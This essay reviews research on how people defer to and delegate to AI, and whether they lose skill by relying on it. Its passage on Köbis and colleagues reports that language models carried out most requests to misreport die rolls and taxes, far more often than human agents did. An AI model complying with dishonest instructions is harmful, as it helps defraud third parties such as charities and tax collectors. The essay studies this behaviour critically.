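Research on forecasting seems to contradict all this. Statistical formulas usually predict better than human experts, yet people often refuse to use them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, or a person, or both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

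*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people making numerical estimates moved them further towards advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. Professional forecasters, however, took less notice of the algorithm than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out in a footnote that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, although other researchers have cited it as if it were about algorithm use in general. People may start out inclined to believe an algorithm, then stop using it when they see it fail. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users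 can always edit an answer, ask again or ignore it, which may be one reason so many people use chatbots they know make mistakes.

Dietvorst's forecasters made a single deliberate choice about whom to rely on, with nothing else to do, whereas Skitka's students in the simulator never chose their aid and had to decide a hundred times, in the middle of other work, whether to check it. A person could therefore refuse to appoint a machine and still follow it when busy. Aversion also requires that people notice the mistake. A wrong forecast will be found out when the real number arrives, but a wrong answer with a plausible explanation may never be.

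### When the chatbot is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted that kind of mistake in a chatbot's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles. One group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a ChatGPT window on the screen, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification in both cases.

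In Shaw and Nave's study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgment.

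The 79.8% is the figure people will remember, but it exaggerates the harm. It leaves out the puzzles on which nobody opened the chat, and it includes people who would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Suppose that an unopened chat window has no effect on anyone. Then the whole fall comes from the 52.8% of faulty trials on which people opened it, and the cost of doing so was

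$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27$$

correct answers in every hundred. By the same reasoning, opening the chat when it was right gained about 46. Both effects are large, and the gain is the larger one. The experimenters also chose how often the chatbot erred. Without the hidden instructions it would probably have solved most of these puzzles, so a habit that served people badly in the laboratory may serve them well at home. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best thing to do.

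The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, and people without it at 65.3, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The chatbot users' confidence did not drop significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which appears even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. Someone who is unsure might look for a second opinion, so false confidence can leave bad advice unchecked.

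Shaw and Nave also tried to make people more careful. In their third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still accepted more than half of them. They also accepted slightly more of the correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). They became more discriminating, whereas Dietvorst's work might lead one to expect people who keep catching a chatbot in errors to turn against its good advice as well. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

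Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer usually adopted it, but about 20% rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves. In the second experiment, some people had only thirty seconds per puzzle. Among them, that share fell to about 6%, and more of those who rejected the chatbot's answer got the puzzle wrong on their own. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would lead us to expect this kind of trouble, since checking takes time and attention.

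People varied a good deal in how many wrong answers they followed. Those who said they trusted AI followed more, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

Shaw and Nave regard cognitive surrender as more than automation bias, because they think AI acts as a third system of thought alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists usually distinguish. But the behaviour they recorded looks much like automation bias. Skitka's students obeyed about 65% of the wrong instructions from an aid that was usually right, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The 80% for Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers isn't directly comparable, because they chose when to ask for advice and had to work out the right answer themselves. Still, the figures don't suggest that people defer far more to a chatbot than they did to a 1990s warning system.

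### Would people have believed a person?

Shaw and Nave did not include a group that received the same wrong answers from a human adviser. A confident colleague with a neat explanation might have persuaded just as many participants. People have always deferred to doctors, lawyers and older relatives, often without checking, so a high rate of deference to AI does not by itself show that people defer more to AI than to each other. Shaw and Nave also did not test whether a chatbot's human-like manner causes the deference, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

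The right way to test whether people defer to machines as such is to give everyone the same advice and change only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or a machine. Logg and colleagues did this with older algorithms and found that people relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's, which is evidence that they gave machines extra credit before they had chatbots. But Logg's participants received only numbers, whereas a chatbot gives reasons in fluent sentences. People might be following those reasons, and would then follow a human adviser who gave the same ones just as readily. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the reasons, a study would need to present the same answers and explanations under both labels, with some of the answers wrong.

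Such a test also has to establish what participants believed about their adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants afterwards said whether they thought their adviser was a human or an AI model, and how likely it was that someone had told the adviser to argue for a wrong answer. A participant who suspects a trick may reject advice for that reason rather than because of the adviser's label.

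Researchers have not yet run the full comparison with current chatbots, so the label effect for older algorithms is the best direct evidence that people defer more to machines than to people. That evidence is suggestive, and the effect did not hold for the professional forecasters.

### Delegation and blame

People may also hand over a decision because they don't want to be responsible for it. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have given this answer to explain errors that had other causes.

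Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this motive directly, in delegation between people. They gave groups of four students in Zurich 20 points per group, which were worth money. One player, the decider, could split the points equally, at 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The decider could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the rest of the group.

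Punishers took an average of 4.27 points from deciders who chose the unfair split themselves. When a decider passed the choice on and the second player chose unfairly, punishers took 3.96 points from the second player and only 1.31 from the decider, even though the decider could have guaranteed a fair split.

Deciders saw the advantage of delegating, and 56% did so when someone could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could. Those who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When people played ten rounds with changing groups, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and punishers did not become harsher toward it. Companies use the same effect. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consulting firm that advertises temporary executives partly by saying they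 can make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that permanent bosses start with a clean record.

Another version of the game replaced the second player with a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Deciders lost 2.98 points when the die chose unfairly and 4.64 when they did so themselves. Delegating to a die thus removed about a third of the punishment, while delegating to a person removed more than two-thirds. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the best predictor of punishment was how much each player's choice had raised the chance of the unfair split. Because a die makes no choice, the decider keeps more of the blame than when delegating to a person.

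An AI system is like the die in that nobody can fine it, but it can act on what the delegator wants, as the second player could.

### What the machine adds

In the first two studies of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the way they instructed it varied.

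| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study made people use the machine and the second let them choose, and the results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to spell out a lie. That is plausible, but no group in these studies used a dial to instruct a human agent. A sales manager who tells the team to hit a target and doesn't ask how gives much the same instruction, so vagueness may be common to loose delegation in general. Köbis and colleagues reply that people can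 be vague with machines in more ways than they can with other people.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, which made the comparison fair. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from machines than from human agents. The fourth study used a tax game in which 35% of the earnings that participants declared went to the Red Cross. People asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. In these requests, people treated the AI almost as they treated another person.

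The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more if they followed their instructions. The four language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. If people make the same requests of both, the models would fully cheat between one and a half and nearly four times as often as the human agents. The gap remained when the researchers secretly swapped the instructions, giving machines those meant for people and people those meant for machines.

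Warning the models reduced cheating. An outright ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about honesty. The four models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may refuse more often, though the oldest of the four was the easiest to restrain.

The main difference with a machine, then, is that it seldom refuses. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, a decider who delegated the choice risked ending up with the fair split, which about 60% of the second players chose. People can refuse dishonest orders, and that has always limited what others can do through them. Cheap AI agents weaken this limit and also make delegation easier and more frequent, which would increase the total amount of cheating even if each person asked for no more than before.

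It is less clear that a machine gives better cover from blame. Nobody in the studies by Köbis and colleagues could punish a delegator, so the results concern how people felt about their own cheating, not how others judged them for it. If victims see an AI as they saw the die, a manager who blames the software for a round of dismissals will get less protection than one who blames a consultant. If they see it as a decision-maker, the software could protect the manager as well as a consultant would, without the fee. Not everyone wants the cover, though. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

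### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence on deference favours the view that AI repeats people's earlier dependence on technology rather than worsening it. In the 1990s, students in a simulator followed faulty instructions at rates roughly comparable to those of people using chatbots, and for reasons that apply equally to both. Concrete feedback helped in the new experiments, as teaching people about their errors had helped in the old ones, but neither came close to removing the problem. People also gave extra credit to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm before chatbots existed. This assessment would change if people were found to accept the same wrong explanation much more often from an AI than from a human expert, by a wider margin than they favoured older algorithms.

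Delegation gives the amplification view some support. People have long wanted to pass on awkward decisions, but that wish has greater consequences when an agent carries out most dishonest requests. The comparison here is with human agents, though, and the older tools that this debate is usually about could not take such requests at all. Even so, the finding fits the amplification view better than the difference-in-kind view, because obedient subordinates are familiar, and Köbis and colleagues found that AI agents complied more often than human ones.

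## Do people lose skill when AI does the work, and more than with older tools?

Following a wrong answer from AI affects one decision, but if working with AI also makes people worse at the work, they will do worse whenever the tool is missing or mistaken. Researchers know more about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place), mostly from short experiments with learners, than about deskilling (losing a skill already learned), which has been studied mainly in doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

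### Fractions with and without a chatbot

The fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* was the first of three randomised trials by Liu, Christian and colleagues, with 1,222 American adults in all. The assistant was GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had already given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers removed the sidebar without warning before the last three problems. Participants lost no money for answering wrongly or skipping a problem. The researchers then repeated the trial with better controls and ran another using reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

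| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the original fractions trial is almost certainly too big, because people with the assistant could pass the screening by copying its answers. The screening and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost most of its weakest members, while the AI group kept its own. If the people removed would have solved, for illustration, 30% of the final problems, including them would narrow the gap from 16 points to about 6.

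The repeat also found a gap of 6 points. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used these to screen people, removing 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that these people had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost its help, so that the screen changed in the same way for both. Accuracy still dropped, but the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The reading trial better supports the claim that people give up sooner. It also screened people before they had any help, but it was small and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

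In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said afterwards that they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group, which had no assistant. The harm seems to fall on those who ask for answers, but people chose how to use the assistant, and that choice probably reflects differences between them. The 12% who reported never using it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Not using the assistant can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably keener or abler, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems at the start. Some of the least keen people probably ended up among the answer-seekers in the same way. Only the 6-point average gap between the AI and control groups comes from a randomised comparison.

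*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a randomised trial that found no significant harm from an AI assistant compared with having none. Fewer than 40% of the people given the plain assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. The researchers suspect that the way their assistant handled requests made it harder to hand over a whole problem, which would explain why their result differs from Liu and colleagues' result.

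"Deskilling" seems the wrong word for the fractions result, because adults who learned fractions at school didn't unlearn them in ten minutes. They missed some practice that the control group got, and they may have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working something out feels slower and more tiring than before, which makes asking for help again more tempting. That is plausible, but the test came minutes after the help stopped, and the effect might be gone by the next morning.

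### Learning something for the first time

Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, in which high-school students learned a new piece of mathematics. Some practised with a chatbot that would solve the problems for them, some with a chatbot tutor that probed what they knew and filled the gaps without giving the answers away, and some without AI. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did better on the practice problems than those without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. Students with the tutor did no worse on that test than those without AI.

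That is a modest success for the tutor, since a tutor should make students better. But it shows that the damage depends on what the chatbot takes over. The students who had the tutor still did the part of the work that people learn mathematics from, much as pupils with calculators still had to decide what to multiply.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for the same effect in the records of students doing mathematics exercises online. Since generative AI arrived, students have spent less time on problems that AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. In later supervised tests, without AI, they remembered less of that material. The software chose some of the retention questions at random, so the decline can't be explained by how it selects questions based on students' readiness. The researchers infer AI use from the timing, and students also changed in other ways over the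 same years. However, a general decline in effort would not obviously show up mainly in problems that AI can easily solve.

Using AI may also affect how well professionals learn new things. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial of 52 software engineers by Shen and Tamkin, at the AI company Anthropic. All the engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and to instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz about what the task had taught them, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. The engineers were already skilled, so this is never-skilling on a small scale, limited to one new thing they could have learned. The trial was small, and a quiz soon after a task can't show what people would have learned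 by using the same code for a month. Still, engineers need to find errors when an assistant writes bad code, so this gap matters more than a gap in remembering commands would.

AI help doesn't always hold beginners back. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Those who had trained with it later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study included only six doctors and didn't assign them to their training at random. But the result makes sense, because trainees still have to look at the spots the AI marks.

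### Losing a skill one already has

The most cited study on deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four clinics that started using an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

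Budzyń and colleagues went back through the records and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. The clinics belonged to a randomised trial in which the date decided whether the AI was on or off, but this before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall.

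Several other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more people off their waiting lists instead, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall in the adenoma detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Much of the fall therefore came from a few doctors who had started with very high rates, and very high rates tend to come down with or without AI.

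The most puzzling number is the one for the days when the AI was on. The doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found alone before they ever had the tool. In the terms of the withdrawal test, with $A$ = 25.3, $U_0$ = 28.4 and $U_1$ = 22.4,

$$2.9 = -3.1 + 6.0.$$

In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, a difference of 2.9 points. The 6.0-point fall in detection without AI looks like lost skill, but detection with AI was also 3.1 points lower than before. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that such tools raise detection by 8.1 points. They suggest that the trials overstated the AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.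 A simpler explanation is that the patients who came after AI was introduced at New Year had fewer adenomas to find. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance after adjusting for the patients, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

A Norwegian trial with a cleaner design found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform about 100 or more colonoscopies each without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They measured how many patients had at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more detected. The experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the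 AI and then to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, that final rate was no different from the starting rate. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

This doesn't quite contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss might be a habit that fades once doctors give up the tool. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they hardly relied on it and therefore lost no skill. You might expect the inexperienced doctors to have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so ending where they began could hide some never-skilling. However, earlier research suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after the first few hundred colonoscopies.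 A few of these doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That is thin support for a worry that 77% of American physicians reported in a recent survey.

Better evidence that people can lose a skill after relying on technology for years comes from software without AI. In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used the same automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when their firm took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This supports the replication view, since relying on ordinary software was enough for them to lose these skills.

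### People who got better

Go and chess players have lived with programs stronger than themselves for longer than almost anyone. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied the moves of professional Go players since 1950 and found that the quality of play improved after programs overtook the best humans. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that early chess computers helped players improve by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce. Players use the programs to criticise their moves and to practise against, but they know they will have to compete without them. Few office workers have a similar reason to practise working without their software.

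*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice than other people did, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had practised with web search or with personal feedback from human editors. Less effort in practice does not always mean less learning, at least when the learner doesn't know what a good letter looks like.

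*The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which found that students who use language models tend to achieve and learn more, with moderate to large effects. These averages are evidence about skill only where students took the tests without the chatbot. Kewenig and colleagues add that journals favour positive results and that the studies differ so much in method that it is too early for a general verdict on AI and learning.

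Cash and colleagues doubt that offloading harms basic mental abilities, because research on cognitive training (memory games and attention exercises sold to improve the brain) has found that people get better at the exercises but barely improve at anything else. The small general improvement that does occur seems to come from using the same mental resources more efficiently.

It is reasonable to infer from the training studies that offloading won't weaken basic abilities, but an ability that is hard to raise above its normal level might still fall below it through disuse. Cash and colleagues also mention that schooling is associated with modest gains in basic abilities. If schooling causes those gains, children who have a chatbot do their schoolwork could miss some of them. The argument is stronger for adults, and the colonoscopy, coding and fractions results can all be explained without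 a change in anyone's basic abilities.

### Chatbots against search engines

A calculator with a fraction key would also have answered the problems in Liu's study on demand, and losing it might have done just as much harm. To find out whether AI is worse than older tools, researchers have to give one group the AI and another group an older tool, then test both groups without the tools. So far, these studies have usually used a search engine as the older tool.

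In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people through scalp electrodes as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no tool. According to EDUCAUSE's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), people who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity than both other groups, particularly in networks associated with memory and creativity, and struggled to recall what they had just written. This famous result is weak evidence of lost ability, because lower brain activity while using a tool doesn't show that the tool causes lasting harm. People can also be expected to remember a text less well if they didn't compose it. With 54 people split into three groups, the estimates are also rough.

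Melumad and Yun (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from a language model or from web search, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. Those who had used the language model spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and people rated it as less helpful. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the fact that people using web search have to open several pages and combine the information themselves, while a language model's summary does this for them.

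Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tested the same idea and found no difference. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, then research it with a chatbot or a search engine, and then list arguments again. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users with 2.58, and the two groups justified their opinions equally well. But chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the research and search users five and a half, so chatbot users gained roughly 0.35 new arguments a minute and search users 0.47. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the AI users spent less time than the searchers, so the two results may be compatible if people learn less per minute from a chatbot but can make up for it by spending longer. Most people also already know the main arguments on the topics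 Yu and Karatoprak Ersen used, which left little room for either tool to help.

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) compared learning with ChatGPT and learning with Google over eight days. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day learning about nutrition and meal planning, and the Google group had to switch off AI summaries. On a final test worth 17 points, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished, against 21 of 40 for Google, so those who finished may not be comparable.

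The participants' diaries are more revealing than their scores. Google users described judging a source by its credibility 43 times in 140 entries, while ChatGPT users never did in 98 entries. On a test question that showed a nutrition label, 95% of the Google group read the label correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group, although the groups had been level on the same question at the start. ChatGPT tended to respond to nutrition questions with a finished meal plan and an offer to write the grocery list. A person can eat well by following such a plan without learning to read a nutrition label.

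The biggest difference appears in *Althea* (2026), a study of people judging whether claims were true. On a later test, people who had earlier searched the web for themselves got 77.1% right, compared with about 58% for those who had used an AI chat system and 49.3% for those who had had no help. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT performed better on programming tasks than students who could use only Google search, but they retained less and felt less ownership of the work. The trial of 52 engineers also compares AI with web search, since both groups could search the web and only one also had the AI.

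People generally learn less from a chatbot than from a search engine when an experiment compares the two. The cover letters are a clear exception, and the study of debated topics may be another. These results favour the amplification view for learners. The cause seems to be how much of the task the tool takes over, which also explained the difference between calculators and satellite navigation. A chatbot takes over more than a search engine does. The experiments provide much less evidence about deskilling, because none of them compares how quickly an established skill fades under the two tools.

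### Whether people notice

People who notice a skill slipping can do something about it, but how hard their work feels is a bad guide. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people predicted how long everyday mental tasks would take, such as finding spelling errors or summarising an article, and another 836 people did them, alone or with an AI. People predicted their unaided times accurately. They expected the AI to save more than a minute per task, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than predicted, and the AI saved time only on the difficult ones. Nearly all the tasks felt easier with AI, and Yu and colleagues think people may have mistaken that ease for speed. They didn't measure skill, but the same mistake could easily hide a loss of it, since the practice that maintains a skill usually feels like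 work.

Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment found that people undervalue help that makes them think. They asked 297 office workers to write two briefs with an AI. For the first brief, one group had on-screen panels that made them state their goals and split the task into parts. This group wrote better briefs, including the second one, when the panels were gone, and remembered the topics better three days later. But they rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring, so a company that judged its product by user ratings would have removed the panels. Everyone had the AI for both briefs, so the skill this group gained was in directing an AI, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would write better alone.

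People seem to notice lost skill more once the help is gone. In the fact-checking study, chatbot users were very confident at first, but by the later test their confidence had fallen to the level of people who had never had help, and their accuracy had fallen too. Melumad and Yun's participants felt less ownership of what they had learned from AI. The little evidence available suggests that people often can't tell an ability is fading while the tool still works. Rinta-Kahila's accountants had presumably felt competent for years, and Kewenig and colleagues cite research on one high-stakes workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in expert judgment that was noticed only later.

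### Ten minutes and fifty years

The 6-point loss after ten minutes of AI use and the near-zero loss from calculators measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is far worse. The loss can't keep growing by 6 points every ten-minute session, because someone who started at 77% would then be unable to solve any fractions after thirteen sessions. It has to level off somewhere, but the experiment doesn't show where. The loss might grow for months, or it might stay at 6 points a day and disappear each night.

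The pupils in the calculator studies were also still doing sums by hand in class. Liu's participants were adults on a website who had no reason to care about fractions and could skip them without penalty. Part of the apparent difference between the tools may come from comparing classrooms with paid online surveys. A chatbot might do as little harm as a calculator did if the school insisted on unaided work. Liu's participants might have given up in much the same way if they had been given a calculator and then had it taken away.

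Nobody can yet study decades of use, because ordinary people have had chatbots only since late 2022. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the length of a study made no significant difference to its results. That is mildly reassuring about whether small harms build up, but no course that researchers could have studied by 2026 was nearly as long as a school career. Chatbots also keep changing. A four-function calculator did much the same in 1990 as in 1974, so studies from different years could be combined. The experiments described here used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and versions of GPT-5, and habits that people formed with one model may not last when the next can do more of the work.

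To run the missing experiment, a school could teach fractions to three groups for a term, one with a calculator, one with a chatbot and one with neither. It could then take the tools away and test everyone the next day and again six months later.

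## Why would people and firms choose a reliance that harms them later?

Some people don't notice a skill fading and so don't really choose to lose it, but many see the loss coming. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a survey of business leaders in which about half already saw workers losing skill to AI, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. Economists have offered several explanations for why people and firms would accept a loss they expect: the early gains may be worth more than the later losses, the people who decide may not be the people who lose, and people may lack the self-control to do what they know is better for them.

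### When the gain is worth the loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker with a single skill, whose output depends on how much of the work goes through an AI tool:

$$y = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

Here $y$ is output, $S$ is skill and $u$ is the share of the work done with AI. The term $(1-u)S$ is what the worker produces unaided, and the bracket is the return on each unit of work done with AI. Within the bracket, $\alpha$ is the same for every user, while $\beta S$ grows with skill, since an expert asks for the right thing and catches mistakes. The term $-\gamma u$ represents diminishing returns, because people hand over the most suitable tasks first and gain less from each further one.

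Skill changes according to a second equation:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,[\bar S(1-u) - S]$$

A worker who does everything unaided ends up at full skill, $\bar S$, while one who uses AI for a quarter of the work drifts towards three quarters of full skill. The learning rate $\kappa$ sets the speed of both forgetting and relearning. At 0.3 a year, half the gap between a worker's current skill and their long-run level closes in about 2.3 years.

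The last part of the model is the discount rate, $\delta$, which sets how much less future output counts than today's. At a rate of 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 90% as much as today's, and output in ten years for 37%. Caosun and Aral assume that the decision-maker foresees the loss of skill perfectly and chooses $u$ to maximize the discounted total.

The arithmetic is simplest when $\beta$ is 1. The skill that a worker stops using directly then contributes just as much through the tool, so experts and beginners gain equally from it, and output simplifies to $S + \alpha u - \gamma u^2$. Let $\bar S$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ all be 1, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.1. Without AI, a fully skilled worker produces 1.00 every year forever, which is worth a discounted total of 10.00.

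Handing over a little more of the work brings an immediate gain of $1 - 2u$ per unit. It also costs practice. Each unit of work handed over drains skill at 0.3 a year, and a lost unit of skill costs one unit of output now and less each year as practice restores it, which adds up to $1/(\delta+\kappa) = 2.5$. The cost per unit is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and the best plan goes on handing work over until the gain has fallen to that level:

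$$1 - 2u = 0.75, \qquad u = 0.125.$$

So the worker uses AI for 12.5% of the work. Output jumps to 1.11, then falls as skill declines towards 0.875. After about seven years, output drops below the 1.00 that the worker would have produced without AI. It settles at 0.98 in the steady state, where skill and reliance stop changing. Yet the plan as a whole is worth 10.16, more than the 10.00 from never using AI, because the years of higher output come first.

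This happens only when AI is moderately useful. If $\alpha$ is below 0.75, the first bit of work handed over costs more than it brings, and the worker does best to ignore the tool. If $\alpha$ is above 1.25, output stays higher than before for good, even though skill still falls. Between the two lies the range in which a well-informed person chooses a lower output later. In general the thresholds are

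$$\bar S\left(1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\delta+\kappa}\right),$$

so the range shrinks as people become more patient, and it would vanish for someone to whom the future counted fully. It also shrinks if skill comes back quickly.

A worker in this position has little reason to complain. Their output ends up 1.6% lower, but their total output over time is 1.6% higher. Caosun and Aral write that the eventual shortfall is typically small. The worker's skill falls much more, by 12.5%, and that loss would show if the tool failed.

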